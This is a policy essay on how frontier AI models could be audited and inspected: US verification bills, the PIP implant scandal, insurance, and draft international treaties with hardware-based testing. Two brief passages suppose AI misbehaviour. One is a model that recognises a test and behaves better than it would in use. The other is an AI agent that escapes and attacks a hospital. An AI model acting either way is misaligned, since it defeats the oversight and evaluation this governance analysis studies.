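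Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026) only directs a state commission to do research, including on whether measurable indicators of risk exist and what a licensing scheme would cost. Connecticut, which the Transparency Coalition's list leaves out, has gone further with a pilot programme that may approve up to five IVOs, according to a summary by the Connecticut General Assembly (2026). Companies can choose whether to use them, whereas Hadfield's original plan required companies to hire a private regulator.

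California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the state's main frontier AI law, does not require an audit either. A large developer must follow its published safety framework, report serious incidents, and send the state summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments. It must also describe how it uses outside assessors, but it could comply by explaining that it makes little use of them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own precautions while officials verify what they claim. The report says California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models. Until it does, the state will depend mostly on what companies and whistleblowers tell it.

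The FRONTIER Act could cancel the Illinois audits before they start. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The June draft limited this bar to three years, but the current bill sets no end date. Courts might have to decide whether duties already in state law count as new. The federal thresholds would also change which developers need an audit. A developer that had spent $2 billion on AI but earned $60 million in three years would need one under the federal bill but not in Illinois. A developer with $600 million in annual revenue and less than $1 billion of AI spending would need one only in Illinois.

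### Competing on leniency

The AI Frontiers essay objects that developers would usually choose and pay the organisations that judge them. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this. An IVO that passed a weak framework could lose its licence, and the under secretary could order another assessment to check its findings. The official who signs each report must certify that it leaves out nothing material. These protections are stronger than those in the White House accord, but an IVO with only one or two clients would still be reluctant to lose a client.

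Revocation is a weak deterrent if the government has to wait for a disaster before using it. Suppose a lenient IVO has two clients, each with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year. The IVO would have about a 90% chance of a clean record after five years. A strict IVO whose two clients each had a 0.1% chance would have a clean record about 99% of the time. The government would probably see two clean records and be unable to tell from them which IVO was lenient.

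Regulatory markets work well for outcomes that happen often enough to count, such as factory injuries or billing errors. Catastrophes are too rare to count this way, which is the main difficulty with using a regulatory market for catastrophic risk. The government would have to examine the methods of the independent verification organizations (IVOs) and repeat some of their tests, which takes much of the expertise that licensing was supposed to make unnecessary.

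Congress could reduce the pressure by having the under secretary assign an IVO to each developer, as the researchers in Gujarat assigned auditors to factories. Supporters of regulatory markets might reply that this removes the reward for finding a faster or cheaper test. That would be a loss, but probably a small one compared with the danger of a developer seeking out a lenient verifier.

### The PIP breast implants

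Europe's certification of medical devices is a test of this system, because manufacturers have long chosen and paid private certifiers that governments approve and supervise. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants, used the German company TÜV Rheinland as its certifier. For years PIP filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. About 300,000 women worldwide received PIP implants.

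TÜV Rheinland visited PIP's factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone and prepared false records. TÜV Rheinland did not test the implants or examine PIP's business records, which might have shown that the company was buying too little medical gel. French health inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures. A court later sentenced PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison.

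PIP deliberately deceived TÜV Rheinland, and the public inspectors also took years to find the fraud, so the scandal does not prove that the fee made TÜV Rheinland lenient. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records, although they had to act on evidence that something was wrong. A certifier that competes for clients has little reason to add unpopular and expensive checks that the law does not require, so regulators would need to write those checks into the licence.

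The FRONTIER Act would provide better access to records than the old European rules did. An IVO could ask for unredacted documents, interview staff and examine systems. Records of computing power could serve the same purpose as PIP's silicone invoices. But the bill gives IVOs access "upon request" and has no provision for unannounced visits, so a dishonest developer would usually have time to prepare.

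The bill is much worse on liability. PIP went bankrupt, so many of the women sued its certifier, TÜV Rheinland, which French appeal courts held liable for negligence in 2021. The FRONTIER Act would block a similar claim against an IVO after an AI catastrophe. A victim or a bereaved family could sue only for death or serious physical injury, and would need clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. Businesses that lost money could not sue. An IVO that followed the rules would be protected even from suits over death or injury.

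Without this immunity, a single catastrophe could bankrupt any IVO, so few organisations would accept the work. But Congress could cap an IVO's liability for negligence instead of abolishing it. A cap of, say, several years' fees would leave the IVO with something to lose and still let it buy insurance.

### Too few verifiers

After the PIP scandal, the EU required surprise visits and supervised certifiers more strictly. Many certifiers left the market or took years to qualify again. Those that remained could not keep up, and the EU postponed its deadlines for older devices by several years. AI would start with far fewer qualified organisations than medical devices had.

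The FRONTIER Act handles this shortage awkwardly. The duty to hire an IVO begins only after the government has licensed one with room for a client, so very strict licensing could postpone the whole system indefinitely. But once a single IVO is licensed, however small, every developer above the threshold would need to have one within a year, when there might still be only one available.

IVOs could subcontract part of an assessment to specialists, such as a biosecurity group, while remaining responsible for the result, so no single organisation would need experts in all of pathogens, cyberattacks and deceptive models. But subcontractors would have to meet the same conflict-of-interest rules, and many of the best candidates have friends, donors or business partners in the industry. The bill also orders the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, to report each year on the number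 of IVOs, their capacity and their independence. The report would reveal any shortage of assessors but would not train more of them.

The number of clients also limits the market. If six developers needed an IVO and each IVO served two, there would be work for three IVOs, too few for the competition that Hadfield's model assumes. Khan's alternative of government testers would avoid the need for a market, if CAISI had enough staff.

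### Compulsory insurance

The AI Frontiers essay proposes replacing this system with compulsory liability insurance for the harm a developer's models might cause. An insurer that judged a developer too generously could lose billions, whereas an IVO would lose its licence. The insurer could also charge a careless developer more each year, without having to decide whether its precautions were acceptable or unacceptable.

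Insurance works less well for the largest disasters, because every policy has a limit. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage, and the policy pays at most $5 billion. The expected loss is $100 million a year for society but only $5 million for the insurer. A $20 million-a-year safeguard that removed the danger would be well worth it for society, but the insurer would have no financial reason to demand it.

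The United States has faced a similar problem with nuclear power since the 1950s. The operator of each large reactor must carry private insurance, currently $500 million. If an accident costs more than that, all the operators share the cost, up to a total of roughly $16 billion. This gives each operator a reason to care how the others run their plants. AI developers could share costs in the same way, although their pool would also have a limit.

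Insurers would also have the same trouble with rare events as the government. They have almost no history of AI catastrophes to base prices on, and an insurer that charged too little might make a profit for many years before anyone noticed. Even if insurance were compulsory, someone other than the insurer would need to be able to stop a model that threatened a disaster too large for any policy to cover.

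### Whom the assessment protects

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed assessment system could miss the most important causes of risk, neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. A licensing law should avoid all three problems.

The article's example is a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. The law appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. It covers only tools that largely determine a hiring decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. Lucas Wright and colleagues looked for audit reports from 391 employers and found 18.

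The FRONTIER Act meets the first condition fairly well. IVOs would examine how a developer governs itself and uses models internally, as well as the products it sells. An IVO would also set the scope of its own assessment within federal rules, which avoids New York's mistake.

The bill does much less about common harms. Its definition of catastrophe would exclude a model that unfairly rejected thousands of job applicants and a chatbot that contributed to 60 suicides in separate incidents. Congress could reasonably reply that a law about catastrophes need not cover everything. The bill leaves states free to regulate the businesses that use AI and to protect children from it.

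The condition about protecting the public is the hardest for the bill to meet, because the bill would take away most rights to sue an IVO and stop states from adding stricter audits, while leaving the developer free to choose its IVO. An earlier version of California's SB 813 would have similarly shielded a developer from some lawsuits if it met standards set by a state-approved private body. Under the version that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September, a court may instead consider such an audit as evidence, but a good result does not decide the case.

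## An international inspectorate: the arms-control record and the draft AI treaties

American and Chinese regulators can't inspect data centres in each other's countries. If either country fears that the other is building a dangerous model, it will need inspectors with a treaty right to enter. No such inspectorate exists for AI, but governments have inspected each other's weapons since the Cold War, and several groups have drafted treaties that would extend the practice to AI.

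### How weapons inspectors work

In the INF Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up a class of medium-range missiles. As Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari recount in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, thirty American inspectors then lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, for thirteen years. They watched every truck that left the gate to make sure none carried the banned SS-20. Inspectors from Moscow did the same at a factory in Utah.

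Missiles were well suited to inspection because they are large and inspectors knew what they looked like. Inspectors at the gate of a data centre could count the chips going in, but they could not see whether the chips were training a medical model or one that writes cyberweapons.

International organisations do most of the inspecting for arms-control treaties with many members. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, carries out about 3,000 checks a year at more than 1,300 nuclear facilities. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has about 100 inspectors. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have declared 97 chemical weapons production plants, and OPCW inspectors have confirmed the destruction of most of them.

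An IAEA inspector checks that nobody has diverted uranium to a weapon. She compares the nuclear material a country has declared with what she measures, and cameras and seals record what happens between her visits. Arms-control inspectors like her don't certify that anything is safe, and a badly run reactor could pass her inspection.

### What 33 treaties suggest

Andersson Sundén and colleagues used a database at Uppsala University that covers 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In bilateral treaties, the two countries inspected each other in 95% of cases. International institutions supplied the inspectors for 47.4% of the mechanisms in multilateral treaties, but for only 4.9% in bilateral ones. Given the total of 99, these percentages imply 18 of 38 mechanisms and 3 of 61.

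The likely reason is the number of inspection teams required. Two countries that inspect each other need two teams, but 30 countries would need 870 if each sent a team to every other. A shared inspectorate is cheaper, and its findings are harder for an accused country to dismiss as a rival's propaganda.

The analysis came out of a two-day research event in April 2026. It counts what governments agreed to and does not measure which inspections caught cheating. Several of the 99 mechanisms come from the same treaty, so they are not all independent decisions. The analysis is still useful evidence about what countries will sign. If the United States and China made a treaty alone, they would probably inspect each other, but if dozens of countries joined, they would have good reason to set up an institution to do it.

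Bilateral treaties have also protected spying. They contain all ten clauses in the database that forbid interference with another country's satellites and other surveillance, and all seven bans on concealment. Institutions use cameras and sensors eight or nine times as often as countries that inspect each other. Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose an AI inspectorate that would continuously monitor electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing, and send people when something looked wrong.

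The Uppsala proposal also aims to fix a weakness in challenge inspections, the short-notice visits that one treaty member can request when it suspects another. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows them, but no member requested one in its first 25 years. Accusing another country is risky, since the accuser may have to reveal a spy's information and will look foolish if the inspectors find nothing. Accusing a country that a great power protects is harder still. Under the proposal, an anomaly in computing use, such as a data centre drawing far more electricity than its declared work requires, would automatically trigger an inspection, so no government would have to make the accusation. The scheme would depend on accurate electricity data, which a cheating government might be able to falsify.

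Staffing would also be a problem. IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier developers may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Few companies compete to hire chemical weapons inspectors, but AI developers would want to hire almost anyone qualified to inspect them. The OPCW also limits its staff to seven years' service, and already loses experienced people as a result. Under the same rule, every good AI inspector would later apply for jobs at the companies she inspects. Inspectors would also have to keep relearning their work, because AI changes substantially every six to 24 months, whereas the chemical inspection rules of 1997 mostly still work.

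### MIRI's draft agreement

The draft treaty that MIRI published in November 2025 is the most detailed plan for an AI inspectorate. It is meant to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, which it defines as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Scher and colleagues, who wrote the draft, think the halt it would impose could last decades.

An Executive Council would govern the agreement. At first its only members would be the United States and China, and both would have to agree to its decisions. The council would appoint the head of a Coalition Technical Body, which would track AI chips, monitor training and set technical rules. The head could change a training limit at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Either country could veto the technical body's decisions.

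The main rules depend on how many operations developers use to train a model.

| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No report or approval needed |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 | The developer's government reports the run in advance, and US and Chinese inspectors must approve it |
| Above 10^24 | Banned, with possible exemptions for safe uses such as medical technology |
| More than 10^23 of further training on a model older than the agreement | Banned |

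The ban would begin at a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a hundredth of the FRONTIER Act's. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train another with that much computation.

The draft also requires countries to put any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s into a declared facility that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so a hobbyist is unlikely to own that many. At half their top speed, they perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, so someone cheating with an undeclared cluster of that size would need about a week to reach 10^22 operations and about two years to reach 10^24.

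If a Chinese company wanted to train a model with 10^23 operations, China would report the plan and give the technical body's staff supervised access to the training code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the facility would check that the code used only methods on an approved list. Training could begin only after both had agreed in writing, and either could refuse or ask for changes. The technical body could then request copies of the partly trained model and order a pause if it saw worrying behaviour.

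An American official could therefore stop a Chinese company from training a model, and a Chinese official could stop Anthropic. No current evaluator or auditor has that power. But the signature would mean only that the planned run was small enough and used familiar methods, not that the resulting model was safe.

### Why MIRI's tests would not certify models

The Coalition Technical Body could also test finished models. It would use the results to decide whether to change the limits on training, on unmonitored chips and on research, but would not certify models that did well. If a model trained with 10^23 operations could do what had once taken 10^24, the body would have a reason to lower the limits.

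Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, and propose limiting the amount of training only as a substitute. Nobody can reliably predict a new model's abilities before training it, and a test afterwards may come too late. Once a dangerous model exists, inspectors have to control everyone who might run it as well as everyone who might train another. A test of abilities also would not show whether a very capable model has the right goals. They argue that no regulator or international standards body knows more about this than the developers do, because nobody yet knows how to align such a model.

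This follows from MIRI's view that evaluations cannot establish an upper limit on what a model can do. The position is consistent, but the agreement sacrifices a great deal, because a cap on training stops harmless models along with dangerous ones, and inspectors could not approve a model on the basis of good test results.

The cap would also weaken with time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the training computation needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year. The draft starts monitoring at 10^22 operations and bans training above 10^24. Better methods would close that hundredfold gap in a little over four years, since 3^4.2 is about 100. A developer could then use 10^22 operations to reach an ability that once took 10^24, and would need no approval. The draft therefore also restricts research on better training methods and more efficient chips,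 though Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. Research on algorithms would also be much harder to inspect, because it doesn't need a factory that inspectors could visit.

MIRI's *Summary* of the draft describes the details of model tests as "secret by default". Other governments could learn which tests the technical body had run and might see a summary of the results. The body's head could release more if that might be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction. Some secrecy is sensible, since a detailed report might show how to draw a dangerous ability out of a model. But the public would have to accept strict limits based on evidence that neither it nor outside scientists could read. The IAEA protects confidential information and still publishes detailed reports on countries' nuclear programmes, so an AI inspectorate could probably publish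 more than the draft expects.

### The veto on challenge inspections

The terms for challenge inspections in MIRI's draft are strong in most respects. A country would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours, and in the meantime officials could watch the site and search vehicles leaving it. Each country could face up to 20 inspections a year.

But MIRI's draft would require the whole Executive Council to agree to every challenge inspection, and China would have a seat on it. If the United States suspected a secret Chinese data centre, China could veto the inspection, and the United States could likewise protect its own sites. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its much larger council votes to stop it. MIRI's draft would work better with a rule like that, or with the automatic trigger from Uppsala.

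The draft partly makes up for the veto with other ways to detect violations. The United States and China would each keep using their own intelligence services, and neither could interfere with the other's satellites. Members would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. American and Chinese auditors could also work inside organisations doing research close to the banned kinds. This would resemble METR's arrangement at Anthropic, except that the auditors would answer to foreign governments.

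If a member concluded that another country was building superintelligence, it could impose sanctions. As a last resort, the draft would allow cyberattacks or military strikes on data centres, including those of countries that never joined. Scher and colleagues argue that countries already act this way when they feel threatened, and that written rules would at least confine an attack to the dangerous equipment. They may be right, but a mistaken inspector or a vetoed inspection could then contribute to a war, which makes an error by the checker more dangerous here than under any other proposal for checking AI models.

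### How would the halt end?

Some other supporters of an international agreement object that MIRI's proposal has no exit plan. They would rather keep building more capable models slowly, for as long as humans can control them, and use those models for safety research. They argue that a ban on AI research would slow the alignment work that must succeed before a halt can end. They also doubt that any agreement would last thirty years. Some of them have run war games of such a regime, and it often broke down.

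MIRI's defenders answer that the agreement has a purpose beyond stopping AI development. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting the restrictions, including an alignment field that has been solving problems for years, broad agreement that its methods would work on superintelligence, and controls against misuse. A single project under global monitoring might then build more advanced AI. The technical body could already exempt some training for safety evaluations. The council could also judge safety cases once researchers produce credible ones, and its members would know far more by then than anyone drafting rules now.

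The reply is partly fair, since it would be foolish to fix the details of a decision that may be decades away. But someone would eventually have to certify that alignment methods work well enough to end the halt. MIRI's draft postpones that decision and then requires two governments to agree on it. If China thought the conditions had been met and the United States did not, the halt would continue until China persuaded the United States or withdrew.

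### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries. It would check that a country had adopted the international safety standards and that its regulator could enforce them. The regulator would oversee developers, so the organization would rarely need to enter a developer's offices. A country with excellent laws but too few inspectors to enforce them would fail. Even the EU, with its small enforcement unit, might have to hire more.

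Trager and colleagues suggest that the standards could, for example, require countries to license models trained with more than 10^24 operations, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. MIRI's ban would begin at the same training threshold.

The organisation would have no police, so it would rely on trade to enforce compliance. Certified countries would refuse to import products made with AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell them advanced chips. Treaties often fail because punishing a violator costs the punisher money, and everyone hopes someone else will do it. Trager and colleagues would make these trade rules a condition of certification, so a country would punish violators automatically unless it changed its own law. If one very large market left, however, others might follow.

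Aviation, shipping and banking already have such bodies. The Financial Action Task Force, which fights money laundering, assesses whether each country achieves 11 defined outcomes and puts those with weak controls on a grey or black list. Banks are more suspicious of customers from listed countries, so governments work hard to get off the lists.

The plan would also protect secrets better than MIRI's, because American officials would inspect American developers and Chinese officials would inspect Chinese ones. Leaks are a serious concern, since historians believe that some countries used their positions in the IAEA to learn about nuclear technology. The plan is also convenient for developers. Two of the twelve people who wrote it worked at Microsoft, which would presumably prefer a familiar regulator to a foreign inspector.

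A small country without experts could ask the organisation to check its companies for it. Hans Blix, who once ran the IAEA, compared outside inspection to the regular check on a lift, which would be less convincing if the owner did it. His comparison shows the plan's flaw for the largest countries. The United States would have to accept a Chinese regulator's word about a Chinese model, and the reason for a treaty is that it would not. The plan also leaves out military AI. It would probably work best among countries that already trust each other's officials but want proof that those officials are doing their jobs.

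### A treaty that would judge the models

The third design comes closest to certifying models. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the earlier proposals and then offers its own, called a conditional AI safety treaty. Any model trained with more than a set amount of computation would need audits during its development. The earlier proposals set the first threshold anywhere from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, while the new treaty would let a network of national AI safety institutes choose the number.

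Those institutes, or other public bodies, would test the models with access to their inner workings. Accredited private auditors could check the developer's security, risk management and safety culture. The network would have to be convinced that a model did not pose an unacceptable risk. If it found that a model did, the developer's government would have to make the developer pause. Unlike MIRI's draft, the treaty would let developers keep building larger models as long as each one passed.

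| | MIRI's draft | International AI Organization | Conditional treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the outsiders judge | The size and methods of a training run | A country's laws and regulator | Whether a model's risk is acceptable |
| Who judges | US and Chinese inspectors | An international organisation | A network of national institutes |
| Result of a failure | The training does not start | Lost trade in AI products and perhaps chips | The developer's government stops the work |
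| Military AI | Covered | Left out | Covered |

The conditional treaty would need much better tests than exist now. Scholefield and colleagues quote the UK AI Security Institute's statement that evaluations cannot currently "act as a 'certification' function". They hope that safety cases and audits of the company will fill the gap. Those would help, but the institutes would still have to decide how much risk is acceptable, and the proposal gives no number or principle for deciding that.

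It also doesn't specify what happens when institutes disagree. The British and American institutes already test some models together, but their governments are friendly. Under the treaty, secrecy might limit each institute to examining models built in its own country, and the other institutes would have to accept its result. If a Chinese institute cleared a Chinese model that American experts thought dangerous, the treaty would be at risk. Scholefield and colleagues suggest that an international body could do the inspections to reduce suspicion. That body would need a way to test a model whose owner didn't want to hand it over.

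### Testing a rival's model without taking it

When a country tests an AI model from a country it distrusts, the developer's country fears that the inspectors will copy the weights, while the inspectors' country fears that the developer will see the questions and train the model to pass, or substitute a weaker model.

MIRI's *Summary* of a 2024 verification paper by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart describes a possible solution, a trusted execution environment. This is a sealed part of a computer that hides its code and data even from the machine's owner. It would run only code that both sides had approved. Nvidia and Apple already sell hardware with versions of it.

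Suppose the United States wants to know whether a Chinese model would help someone make a biological weapon. Chinese officials encrypt the weights and American officials encrypt the questions. Both sides read and approve the program that will put the questions to the model and score its answers. The chip then decrypts the weights and questions inside the sealed area, runs the test and releases only the score, so neither side sees what the other encrypted.

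To catch a substituted model, the inspectors would check that the weights and code in the test were the same as those in training or in daily use. A chip can calculate a hash of these files, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single number in them. The inspectors would compare the hash from the test with one that secure chips had taken when the developer finished training the model or put it into service. A weaker substitute would have a different hash, and the test would be void. An honest developer's test would also be void if the developer had updated the model in the meantime, so each update might need a new test.

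The fingerprints can't reveal an undeclared model. China could submit its public model for testing and keep a more dangerous one on hidden chips. Inspectors would still need to know where the chips are, which is why MIRI's draft begins with a register of them.

Current chips are also not secure enough for this. A well-resourced government could extract the private key that a chip uses to sign its reports and forge a report that the right model had taken the test. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop safeguards good enough to stop a government from cheating secretly. China might also hesitate to rely on American-designed hardware.

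Even perfect hardware would prove only that the same model took the test. The model might still recognise the test and behave better than it would in use. Evaluators could run more realistic tests inside the sealed area, but they would need the Chinese side to approve a program that is complicated enough to be realistic yet lets no secrets out, which may be harder than building the chip.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

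The United States and China held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, while Trump publicly rejected guardrails. Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington on 25 September. The meeting produced no binding agreement on AI, and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said there were "no specific new AI developments", according to Mills (2026) in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*. The two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and to discuss a way to notify each other about AI incidents.

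The CBS News headline, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), makes this sound more definite. The White House also announced that the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence".

A channel for reporting incidents could still be valuable. If an American AI agent escaped and attacked a Chinese hospital, officials in Washington could quickly tell Beijing that it was an accident. But each side would choose what to send, so neither could use the channel to check the other's models.

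The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish minimum guardrails and discussed superintelligence without settling on a definition. The United States had tightened its limits on selling advanced chips to China just before the meeting. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety.

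The next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how this would work. The agreement would be very hard to verify. An inspector might confirm that a weapon's controls include a button for a human to press, but could not tell whether the officer pressing it had thought about the decision or simply followed the AI's recommendation.

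Neither government announced a limit on training, a joint test or a right to inspect. MIRI's plan for reaching its agreement starts with joint declarations and some sharing of information, followed by secure channels between officials and then advance notice of large training runs. Only later would the two countries try out ways of checking each other's chips. The talks have produced parts of the plan's first two stages.

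### Who would let the inspectors in?

The IAEA is a weaker precedent for inspecting the United States and China than it seems. Trager and colleagues point out that its inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty verify only the declarations of countries without nuclear weapons. The five countries allowed nuclear weapons under the treaty shared an interest in stopping others from getting them, and they didn't have to open their own weapons programmes to inspection. An AI inspectorate would have to begin with the United States and China, which lead in AI and are competing with each other.

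American companies have accepted some foreign inspectors under a 1998 law that lets the OPCW into private chemical plants. But the law also allows the president to refuse an inspection that might threaten national security, and it forbids inspectors from taking samples out of the country. If the national security exception also applied to AI, the president would have grounds to refuse inspections at almost any frontier developer, since the government now treats frontier models as important to national security.

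Developers would also object that inspectors could learn their trade secrets. MIRI's draft forbids inspectors to remove storage devices or data from a training facility, but a Chinese inspector who had read an American company's training code could still remember a good idea from it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that inspections might leak sensitive information and that their agreement would give up the American lead in AI. They think the danger of extinction justifies both risking leaks and giving up the lead, but someone who considers that danger remote would have little reason to agree.

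MIRI's agreement would give China easier access to AI chips, which it wants. Members could normally buy chips from each other as long as the technical body tracked them, whereas American policy is now to restrict sales to China. In return, China would have to declare its data centres to its main rival and let that rival's officials approve its training runs. A government that suspected the agreement was a way to keep it behind might well prefer to make its own chips.

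Other countries would have much less say. The Executive Council could amend MIRI's agreement without their votes, and countries that refused to join could face sanctions or worse. The United States and China could probably enforce such rules, but people in India or Brazil might reasonably ask who gave them the right. Trager and colleagues would include members from less advanced countries and civil society on their organisation's board. The rest of the world would then find its verdicts easier to accept, but the two most powerful members would be less willing to submit to them. The IAEA compromises by reserving some seats on its board for the countries with the most advanced nuclear technology.

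Taiwan needs a separate arrangement, because it makes most of the world's AI chips and China would not accept it as a member state. It has never been a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a separate country, but it lets IAEA inspectors in under an agreement with the agency and the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest using the same kind of agreement for AI.

Countries can also stop accepting inspectors. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. The United States withdrew from the INF Treaty in 2019, accusing Russia of violating it, and Russia announced in 2025 that it would no longer observe the treaty's limits. Under MIRI's draft, a departing member would give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large clusters of AI chips before leaving. A small country might comply under pressure, but it is hard to see who could make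 the United States or China do so.
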